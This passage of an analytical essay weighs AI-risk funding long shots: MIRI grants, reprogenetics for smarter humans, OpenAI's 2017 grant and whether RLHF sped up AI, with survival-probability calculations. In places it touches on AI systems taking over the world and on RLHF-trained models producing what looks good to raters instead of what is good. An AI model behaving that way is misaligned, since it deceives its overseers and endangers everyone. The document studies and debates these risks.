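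Suppose such a surprise has a 5% chance of happening, and survival would then be 40% likely with a capable team in place and 20% likely without one. Keeping the team ready adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, ten times as much as the scheme with three assumptions. The argument resembles the earlier one about easy worlds. Its weakness is that assuming a 5% chance of unspecified good news can be as comforting as relying on a clever scheme. Yudkowsky accepts that most surprises make things worse.

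### Playing to outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, agreed with the essay's strategy but disliked its attitude. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he borrowed his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a possible development that would win the game from a losing position. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing slowly, so she should work out which cards could win and play as though one of them is coming, even if it probably isn't. If two of the 40 cards left in her deck would win, she has a 5% chance of drawing one next.

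Ladish said people would have to find real outs first, which might take most of their time, rather than pick an unlikely scheme and hope. He also separated two kinds of assumption that Yudkowsky's warning tends not to distinguish. If any successful plan needs several unlikely things to go right, it is reasonable to work on one of them even though the others will probably fail, but not to assume something merely because it makes a favourite plan look feasible. Human intelligence amplification, which Yudkowsky and Soares both came to favour, is an out of the first kind if they are right that people with their present abilities can't solve alignment.

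A reader replied that nobody knows their outs in life the way a card player does. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they never noticed. Suppose the chance of survival is 5%, with one percentage point from an out the funder knows about and four from developments nobody has foreseen. A project that doubles the chance of the known out adds one point, but it does net harm if it reduces the other four by more than a quarter. If the known out accounted for four of the five points, doubling it would add four points, and the project could destroy at most one. Ladish's advice is therefore sound when the funder knows nearly all the outs, but it becomes riskier as more are missing from the funder's list.

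Another reader noted that one out may be that the position is less bad than it looks, in which case the player should mostly make ordinary good moves. Also, a hundred people who each play to a different out may get in one another's way, which can't happen to a single card player.

Ladish answered that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. He said he didn't know of any himself, but was working on things an out would probably require. He thought too few people were trying to make good plans, and that constant predictions of failure made this worse. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's predictions had damaged their motivation. His critic replied that it's much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish hoped that people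 drawn to destructive plans would mostly be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example, though Aum still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

The reply about unknown outs seems right, but it counts against some long shots much more than others. Buying out compute chokepoints changes the situation for everybody, while a few mathematicians working on logical uncertainty leave almost every other out unchanged, apart from the money spent on their salaries and the other work they might have done.

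### Was the work a waste?

Critics of long shots say the main loss is what the money and researchers could have done elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million, and some very able people gave years to the work. The private project produced essentially nothing that others could use, and the public theory has had little visible effect on the safety of AI systems.

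How much was lost by funding MIRI depends on what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Suppose spending it on steady work would have raised the chance of survival from 5% to 5.05%. The grants to MIRI were then the better choice if they had more than about a one in 1,900 chance of averting a catastrophe, ignoring any harm they did. Yudkowsky and Soares thought nearly all other alignment research was hopeless, so in their view the grants needed an even smaller chance of success. Open Philanthropy thought other research directions were more promising, so in its view the grants needed a larger one. The two sides could agree on everything about MIRI's results and still disagree about whether the money was wasted.

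The loss of talent may have been smaller than the loss of money. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to increase the total number of people working on the problem, and mostly not to draw researchers away from places where they would do more good. Few such places existed then. This defence would be weaker today, because a gifted mathematician who wants to work on AI safety has many more employers to choose from.

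The failure is weak evidence against the original bet. A funder might think a project equally likely to have a 5% chance of success, which would make it an excellent grant, or a 0.1% chance, which would make it a poor one. If the project fails, the probability that it was an excellent grant falls only from 50% to 49%, because failure was the expected result either way. After 20 independent failures of the same kind, it would still be 27%. A MIRI employee later called the failed push the right bet for this sort of reason, and added that the organisation's forecasts of its own success had been fairly accurate. Outsiders can't check that, because MIRI hasn't published the forecasts with their results.

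If failure proves so little, it is fairer to judge a funder by what it knew when it paid and whether it asked for evidence that would have changed its mind. This standard doesn't excuse every failed project. The $500,000 grant in 2016 is easy to defend by it, because the sum was modest, the approach was neglected and few people could judge it, and Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep paying after two or three years without a stronger case. The $7.7 million grant in 2020 is harder to defend on Open Philanthropy's published reasons, because it was far larger, MIRI's main project was mostly undisclosed, and the stated arguments had hardly changed.

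## Human intelligence amplification: a long shot that needs decades

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, spent seven years at MIRI. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he wasn't clever enough to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity, and he doubts that anyone alive is. He now wants there to be people who are clever enough, and the form of human intelligence amplification he favours is reprogenetics, which would let parents choose some of their future children's genes.

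He defended this strategy in *FAQ* (2026), an essay for people who think advanced AI will arrive too soon for intelligence amplification to help. He thinks alignment research lacks insight rather than money, so a generation with many more brilliant people might solve the problem. If they couldn't, they might find another way to avoid catastrophe, such as a lasting ban on dangerous AI. Like Ladish, he calls this playing to our outs.

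The plan is slow because the biology isn't ready and the children would then need at least 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can think through new problems and improve itself so well that it would probably take over the world soon after someone built it. He accepts that if this happens within 15 years, reprogenetics will have been almost useless.

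### From a genome to a child

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* divides the work into four tasks. Scientists have to choose a genome, make a cell that contains it, find out what state the cell must be in to grow into a healthy baby, and put the cell in that state.

He thinks the problem of choosing a genome is solved well enough. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score should therefore produce a person about 3.3 standard deviations above average in IQ, or 50 points. He now aims higher, for an average IQ of about 175 among the children of parents who want this. By the same arithmetic, that would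 take a genome 15 standard deviations above average on the score, unless the scores improve or the parents start well above average.

Nobody knows how far this arithmetic holds. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a rival proposal, describes a model predicting an IQ of about 900 for the best possible genome. Its author doesn't believe the figure, because a simple sum of small effects must break down somewhere. Benson-Tilsen says the effects seem to add up normally out to about two standard deviations from the average, but he is aiming for five.

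Scientists could make the cell by editing the DNA of stem cells. They could also imitate the DNA shuffling that happens when the body makes eggs and sperm, keep the cells with the best scores, and repeat. Editing already works on a small scale, but nobody can yet reliably reproduce the shuffling in a laboratory.

The main bottleneck is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marks and packaging that control which genes are active. An ordinary cell has the wrong state for making an embryo. Pet cloning has shown the risks. According to Benson-Tilsen, cloners, especially early on, made hundreds of embryos to get one or a few healthy animals, while many others died or had serious defects. Scientists might avoid the problem by learning to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, or by assembling chromosomes that already carry the right marks.

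Benson-Tilsen admits in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* that he isn't a biologist and that plans in this field look simpler to an outsider than they are. He still thinks the work would take a much smaller effort than the Manhattan Project. One reason for optimism is that parents who want to protect their children from disease would need nearly all of the same technology. Much of the research will therefore happen without money from people worried about AI, and a grant can mostly make it happen sooner.

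### Why he doubts that adults would be faster

The obvious way to avoid waiting for children to grow up is to make adults smarter. Benson-Tilsen agrees with this reasoning and says he would probably join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he expects the research to take decades, mainly because nobody knows what to do to an adult brain.

Billions of living people provide evidence about which genes are associated with intelligence, but methods for making adults more intelligent are harder to test. A researcher may wait a year for a single result from a volunteer, who may score higher on the second test simply from practice. Animal experiments help little, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people.

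Adult brains are also hard to reach and have lost much of their flexibility. Even on optimistic assumptions, Benson-Tilsen thinks gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses a large effect would need more than a million. If each tenfold increase takes several years, implants won't reach that number quickly either.

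This is a good argument that adult methods will be slow, but it doesn't show that reprogenetics will be faster. An adult method that took 35 years to develop would still be ready before a genetic one that took 20 years and then needed another 20 for the children to grow up. Living people show what ordinary combinations of genes do, but Benson-Tilsen's plan depends on very unusual ones. This weakens his claim that reprogenetics probably doesn't need a full test from genome to adult. A critic pointed out that learning from each attempt would take decades and involve people who never agreed to take part.

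### What ten years are worth

Benson-Tilsen answers the timing objection with a short calculation. He treats the arrival of AGI as a catastrophe unless a rescue comes first. Suppose the rescue will come in year 50, and extra work now could bring it forward to year 40. The earlier rescue changes the outcome only if AGI would have arrived between those years.

The hazard rate, h, is the probability that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If h is constant, the chance of reaching year t without AGI is (1 − h)^t, and the gain from the earlier rescue is

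(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, this is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point. The table shows the same calculation for other dates.

| Median arrival of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.08 |
| 6.6 years (h = 10%) | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 13.5 years (h = 5%) | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
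| 24 years | 31.5% | 23.6% | 7.9 |
| 31 years | 41.0% | 32.8% | 8.2 |
| 100 years | 75.8% | 70.7% | 5.1 |

With a constant hazard rate, the gain is at most 8.2 points. If AGI is likely to come soon, the world is unlikely to last until year 40, and if AGI is likely to come very late, it is unlikely to arrive between years 40 and 50. All the figures assume that AGI would certainly be fatal, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would halve them.

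Current AGI forecasts differ enough to change the answer greatly. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is 24 years away, which makes the gain about 8 points. The institute's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

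In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. Such a system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on exam and programming questions. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was August 2028. A median four years away, in mid-2030, falls between those dates, and the gain with that median is a hundred times smaller than with a median 24 years away.

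Benson-Tilsen's argument is about an AI that takes over the world, which none of these definitions describes. One commenter on the *FAQ* thought that AI systems based on the models of 2031 would very likely be able to build their own successors, but might do so slowly for many years before becoming much more dangerous. On that view, AGI could arrive, by some reasonable definition, well before an AI takes over the world.

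Benson-Tilsen himself thinks nobody should be more than about 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. He attributes most of AI's rapid progress to copying skills from human data, and says people still learn from far fewer examples and are better at forming new concepts. He also doubts that AI's help with coding speeds up the most important research. Another commenter objected that his fullest arguments dated from 2023 and 2025, and that AI had since proved new theorems and become good at hacking. He replied that he had never doubted it would do such things. That may be true, but he didn't say what result would change his mind, so his theory is hard to check before it is too late.

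### Uncertain dates and a possible halt

A funder who doesn't know which forecast to believe should average the gains under each forecast rather than average the dates. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the four-year median is right and a 20% chance that the 24-year one is. The average gain is 1.6 points, almost all of it from the slower forecast. The overall median would be about five years, and a constant hazard rate with that median would give a gain of only 0.3 points. Doubt about which world we are in counted against the long shot in the discussion of the 2026 proposal, but it counts in favour here because a slow project can only matter if the world lasts long enough.

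An international halt of the kind MIRI wants could matter even more. Suppose countries stop work on AGI for 30 years, and the hazard then returns to the level that gives a four-year median. By year 40 the world has faced only ten years of danger, so bringing the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 raises the chance of survival by 14.6 percentage points instead of 0.08. Even a 1% chance of such a halt adds more to the expected gain than all the cases without one.

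Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to find a lasting solution. This is his strongest point, and it means that people who expect AGI very soon have little reason to fund reprogenetics unless they think a long halt is possible.

### From a rescue to a grant

The calculation so far gives the value of a guaranteed rescue and a full ten years, but no grant buys either. According to *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, Benson-Tilsen's organisation aims to speed up the whole field of reprogenetics, so its donors pay for some fraction of the acceleration, and the technology may still fail.

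Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology works and a 20% chance that the people it produces then find a way out. Suppose also that a grant brings everything forward by one month, which is a 120th of ten years. At a hazard rate of 5%, the grant raises the chance of survival by

5.2 points × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1/120 = 0.0043 points,

or about one in 23,000. With a 24-year median it is one in 15,000, and with a four-year median one in 1.5 million. A steady grant only has to do better than that, and someone who expects AGI in four years should find one easily.

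Whether a grant gains a month depends on how many others are funding the same work. Benson-Tilsen asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on amplification. He argues that when funders each decide that AGI is coming soon, they all choose fast projects and leave the slow ones with almost nothing, even if they are right about the timing. This is a fair criticism of funders who rank causes without looking at what others fund. But being third is an advantage only if three people can make a difference in a field that depends on large advances in stem cell biology.

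### Ending the danger or postponing it

Survival has so far been worth 1 whenever it happens. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asked what surviving is worth if the danger continues afterwards. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives

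v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, or v/r in total. The project's expected value is therefore fv, whatever r is. When r is higher, the project removes more risk, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less, so the two effects cancel.

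A lasting reduction in risk is worth much more than a temporary one. If the risk falls permanently from 50% to 10%, the value of the future rises from v to 9v, a gain of 8v. The same reduction lasting only one century is worth 0.8v.

The difference affects the choice between steady work and a long shot. The table compares a safeguard that cuts this century's risk from 50% to 10% with a breakthrough that lowers the risk to 0.1%, but only from next century onwards. Children with amplified intelligence might also come too late to reduce this century's risk.

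| | Risk would stay at 50% | Risk would fall to 0.1% after this century anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard for this century | 0.8v | 400v |
| Breakthrough from next century | 499v | 0 |

A long shot at the breakthrough is better than the certain safeguard if the danger persists and the long shot's chance of success is more than about one in 620. If the danger is about to pass anyway, the breakthrough is worthless, and the funder should do everything possible to get through this century.

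The level of a persistent risk can matter too. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth v when the risk is 1%, but only 0.02v when it is 50%. The breakthrough loses less than half its value over the same range. So if steady work removes a fixed number of percentage points, high, persistent risk favours projects that end the danger over those that postpone it. If steady work instead removes a fixed fraction of the risk, its value doesn't fall as the risk rises, and the case for the breakthrough depends only on whether the risk persists.

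Thorstad argues instead that pessimism about extinction makes reducing the risk less valuable, so the money may do more good for people alive today. Harris writes in *Summary* that preventing extinction then becomes one of several competing priorities. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk would be enormously valuable if the danger were high now and soon became very low, but he finds the arguments for expecting this weak. For example, he says that people who hope humanity will grow wiser don't explain how that would reduce the risk enough. A generation of geniuses might be one explanation, though intelligence isn't the same as wisdom. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, a large omission for anyone who worries mainly about AI.

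*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that extinction risk is constant. If humanity survives the transition to advanced AI, that danger may not return. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the estimated chance of survival. A risk of 0.1% a year leaves less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, but if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance is about 18%. The reply gives a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its author admitted to a sceptical reader was a subjective judgement.

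Even a 5% chance that the danger will pass after this century is enough to undermine Thorstad's conclusion, because it raises the value of the safeguard in the table from 0.8v to about 21v. But the reply also weakens the case for the long shot, which now needs a 4.4% chance of success to beat the safeguard.

### Brilliant people on both sides

Some of the people with amplified intelligence may build dangerous AI instead of preventing it. Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) addressed this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* after several people had raised it with him. A critic of the *FAQ* said that earlier attempts to get very clever people to think about AGI had mostly made it come sooner, and that what the world lacks is good judgement.

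Benson-Tilsen replied that it lacks people who are both intelligent and wise. Genetics can supply only the intelligence for now, but with enough intelligent people, some should turn out wise as well. He also suggests that a credible plan for progress through human intelligence would weaken the case for building AGI, although he doesn't expect a large effect. In *New cause area* (2026) he said amplification would probably reduce the risk overall, but he wasn't sure.

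His doubt is justified, because a small acceleration can cancel the benefit. Suppose the hazard rate is 5%, and the amplified people start work in year 30 and raise it to 6%. If they are certain to find a way out in year 40, the gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. If they might fail, leaving the rescue to come in year 50 as before, they need about a 28% chance of success for the project to help at all. With the 20% chance in the grant example, it would do net harm. If they raised the hazard rate to 10% instead, that would cancel the benefit even if they were certain to succeed.

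### Altering children who can't consent

Unlike an adult, a future child can't consent to an experiment on their own brain. Benson-Tilsen answers that children don't consent to being born either, or to most of what their parents choose for them. He wants the field to ask the children, once they are old enough, whether they feel wronged, and to share their answers with later parents. That would help later children more than the first ones, who would bear most of the risk from an untested method.

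Other critics compare reprogenetics with eugenics, which led governments to sterilise people by force. Benson-Tilsen says the two are opposed, because eugenicists wanted authorities to decide which traits were good, while he wants parents to decide without pressure. One critic replied that Benson-Tilsen won't be in charge once the technology exists, and that societies have often mistreated groups they considered inferior. Benson-Tilsen agrees that an authoritarian government might make parents choose obedient children, but thinks the worst outcomes are unlikely. He proposes professional rules, independent checks on companies' claims, and research to make the technology cheap and equally accurate for people of all ancestries. These plans are sensible, but they depend on many people he can't control.

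Discussing the subject can also damage other people's work. A reader of *New cause area* said that repeated discussions drove people away from effective altruism, the movement the forum belongs to, and hurt the movement's reputation in global health.

Most of these harms aren't counted in s. A child born with a serious illness, or a policy that pressures parents, is bad whether or not humanity survives. Benson-Tilsen wants society to judge reprogenetics by whether it is good for the children, without considering AI, partly because having children in order to save the world treats them as tools. A funder motivated by AI risk can't follow that advice completely, but can refuse to support anything that would be wrong if AI turned out to be safe.

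## OpenAI's 2017 grant and training from human feedback: help that may have hastened the danger

Critics of AI safety work say that some of it has already hastened the danger. Their two main examples both involve OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, then a small research organisation, mainly to gain a say in how it handled safety. Meanwhile, safety researchers at OpenAI were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Five years later OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and its success drew billions of dollars into AI.

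### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant was $30 million over three years, eight times the size of MIRI's three-year grant that year. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

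Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Like other funders of long shots, it said it would invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". If AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to react to events rather than bet on one line of research.

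The forecast about OpenAI's importance came true, and the stated reservations now look mild. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might have to stay secret, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It published no estimate of how much its support might speed up OpenAI's research, the effect critics now complain about most. It did disclose that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

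Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI cared little about the money, it must be getting something else from the deal, an endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. An endorsement can do harm out of proportion to the grant's size, for example by persuading safety-minded engineers to work on the most advanced AI.

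A defender of the grant, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, said it was a misunderstanding to think OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had been happy to have the funder join but hadn't needed it. If so, the money probably did little to speed OpenAI up, but Altman also had little reason to concede much in return. The seat was worth something, since OpenAI had only four directors in early 2018. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety, but admitted that any one director's effect is hard to establish. Karnofsky has accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal.

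Christiano took a similar gamble in 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which has the formal power to halt the release of a model. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thought the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. If his presence cut the three-year risk by a hundredth, from 15% to 14.85%, the reduction would be far larger than most grants could realistically achieve.

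One reader objected that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, before any release. A former OpenAI researcher feared that Christiano would stop speaking frankly about AI companies, and said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, the writer included, to behave with less integrity. A funder who buys influence may become less willing to speak out, and that effect is as hard to measure as the influence.

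### How human feedback trains a model

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to continue text. Given a question, it may simply continue with more questions. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good answers that people have written, which is called supervised training. RLHF then adds three steps:

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and people pick the one they prefer.
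2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

The usual formula for the second step is the logistic function again. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

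If A leads by 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 2, about 88%. Once these predictions are accurate enough, the model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, which makes the method practical.

Christiano led this work as safety research. Nobody knows how to write down a rule for what people want, but people can often recognise what they want when they see it. The simplest plan he could see for aligning powerful AI was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for that. He and his colleagues tried the method in simple simulated environments and then on language models.

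He saw RLHF as a first step. A model trained on people's approval learns to produce what looks good to them, whether or not it is good. He therefore hoped to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't assess alone.

The first step turned out to be very useful commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. ChatGPT came out that November, and one bank estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January.

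### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted it once it mattered more. Safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed AI up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

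In return, the field got a working version of the most basic method. Christiano argued that researchers can't do much about harder problems, or convince others that those problems exist, until someone has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and had a simple chat format, and because the public hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

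Three comparisons bear on this disagreement, but none settles it. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and trained the next version with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano said the later version was only modestly better in the tests he had seen. But text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the small gap doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without human feedback.

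Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano. Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assumes the larger model had already had supervised training. If it was ordinary GPT-3, the result can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of supervised training, because InstructGPT had both. InstructGPT was also trained to produce answers preferred by the kind of people who then judged it, which would inflate its score.

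The third comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its strange and aggressive answers. Habryka saw it as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and easier to control. It is much less clear whether a somewhat worse chatbot in the same free format would have been nearly as popular.

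### Would someone else have done it?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that speeding up AI hardly matters if others would soon do the same work. One reader told Christiano that, by this logic, his research had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most science has an effect in this way.

That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Suppose that having RLHF a year early adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the faster AI progress it causes subtracts 0.2. If others would have developed RLHF only three months later, both figures shrink to a quarter, and the net loss falls from 0.1 points to 0.025. The shorter lead makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make a harmful project beneficial.

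Ngo adds that the "someone else" was often another safety researcher. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he pushed for large language models and then led the development of a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, did similar work. If each of these people excused their own part by pointing to the others, that would not excuse the group.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, a buildup that makes later progress faster. The public would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would then have jumped. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn. The argument works only if some other ingredient stays scarce, so it becomes weaker each time someone uses it to speed up another one. His reply is convincing against overhangs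 as a general excuse, but less so against Christiano's separate point that researchers learn most from AI systems that are close to being dangerous.

Christiano thought the best argument against the value of his work was that the methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF mostly didn't work on GPT-3. He had underestimated the size of model they needed by a factor of about a hundred. He could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on research that suited smaller models. That makes the benefit of starting early look smaller, whatever one thinks of the harm.

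By the end of their exchange, Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the effect at eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Both relied on rough guesses about how much companies were investing in AI and how quickly investment produces progress. Researchers can measure how much RLHF improves a model's answers, but they can't observe what Google would have done if the chatbot released in 2022 had been worse.

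It is unclear what else would have been different. ChatGPT's release also made politicians and the public take the danger more seriously, which MIRI cited as a reason for turning to policy. Christiano thought that prompting this kind of concern a week earlier might even be good.

### What a lost year costs

Bringing a catastrophe forward by a few weeks does harm even if everyone is going to die anyway, because people lose those weeks of life. The break-even condition for harm leaves out this loss because it counts only whether the catastrophe happens.

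Suppose extinction is almost certain, and a project has a 20% chance of bringing it forward by one year. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 0.2 × 8 billion, or 1.6 billion life-years. If survival would give each person another 40 years on average, one percentage point of survival is worth 0.01 × 8 billion × 40, or 3.2 billion life-years. The project has to raise the chance of survival by half a percentage point to offset the expected loss. If it raised that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, its expected harm would be five times its expected benefit.

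The general formula, for a baseline s and an expected acceleration of d years, is

cost in percentage points of survival = 100 × (1 − s) × d/40.

Most of the harms in earlier examples shrink as the baseline chance of survival falls, because there is less chance of survival left to lose. The harm from bringing AI forward grows, because it takes years from people only in worlds that don't survive. It therefore matters most for the people who are most tempted by desperate measures. At a baseline of 50%, the same project does only a quarter of a point of harm.

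The table gives the cost of various delays lost, for someone who thinks extinction is almost certain.

| Extinction comes sooner by | Life-years lost | Gain in survival needed to offset it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 66 million | 0.02 |
| 1 week | 150 million | 0.05 |
| 4 weeks | 610 million | 0.19 |
| 8 weeks | 1.2 billion | 0.38 |
| 16 weeks | 2.5 billion | 0.77 |
| 1 year | 8 billion | 2.5 |

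Christiano's guess about his own work corresponds roughly to the first row. If Habryka is right, and half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, the method shortened the time available by four to eight weeks. To make up for that, it would have to add 0.19 to 0.38 points to the chance of survival, which is a lot for any single line of research.

The 2017 grant's expected harm looks smaller. If the grant had a 10% chance of bringing extinction forward by one month, Karnofsky's influence needed only about a one in 4,800 chance of averting the catastrophe to compensate. Even the grant's defender couldn't say whether it had that chance.

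Faster progress also lowers the chance of survival itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. If a year of preparation adds one point to the chance of survival, losing four weeks lowers it by 0.08 points, in addition to the figure in the table.

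Which of the two harms is larger depends on whom the funder counts. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the lost years are the larger harm in this example. Someone who also counts future generations may value survival a thousand times as much, which reduces the half-point in the first calculation to 0.0005 points. The harm from lost preparation stays the same, so that person should worry almost entirely about the effect on safety research.

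### Telling safety research from capability research

Funders could avoid these drawbacks by supporting research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with their general capabilities, so a company can present an ordinary advance in capabilities as progress on safety. It was also hard to predict which benchmarks would show this correlation, so the paper recommends reporting it for new ones.

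Checking correlations between benchmarks would catch some mislabelled research, but it might well have missed RLHF. Christiano thought RLHF did little for the abilities that make AI dangerous and affected progress mainly by making AI systems more useful. Those correlations don't measure that usefulness or the investment it attracts.

Another approach is to go by intentions, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts a project as part of the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This is reasonable for deciding which subjects the field should cover, but much too generous for deciding what to fund. Ngo recalls a colleague at OpenAI saying that WebGPT, a model that could search the web, counted as alignment work because it would be more honest if it could look things up. Several safety researchers joined the project, and a member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT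 minus the Web".

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, even under attack, while most AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average. For safety research, the 0.1% of cases in which a model fails a test therefore matter more than the 99.9% in which it passes. A funder could use this distinction to ask applicants what failure they hope to rule out. WebGPT's supporters would have had trouble answering, though they could have named something.

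Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment and capability research can no longer be rescued. He would rather support people of high integrity who want a deep scientific understanding of AI and who state publicly which facts would change their minds. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check, agreed that alignment and capability aren't cleanly separate but drew the opposite conclusion. In his view, many of the faults customers notice in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help sales, and researchers who avoid every question that touches on capability will do worse science. He also defended starting with RLHF, because researchers needed a simple method for comparison to tell whether a more elaborate one added anything.

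A common rough calculation supports him. Let A be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, and B the amount that their work speeds up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly. Let C be how much worse a month of faster capabilities is than a month of faster safety research is good. The harm from safety research, as a fraction of its benefit, is then

A × B × C.

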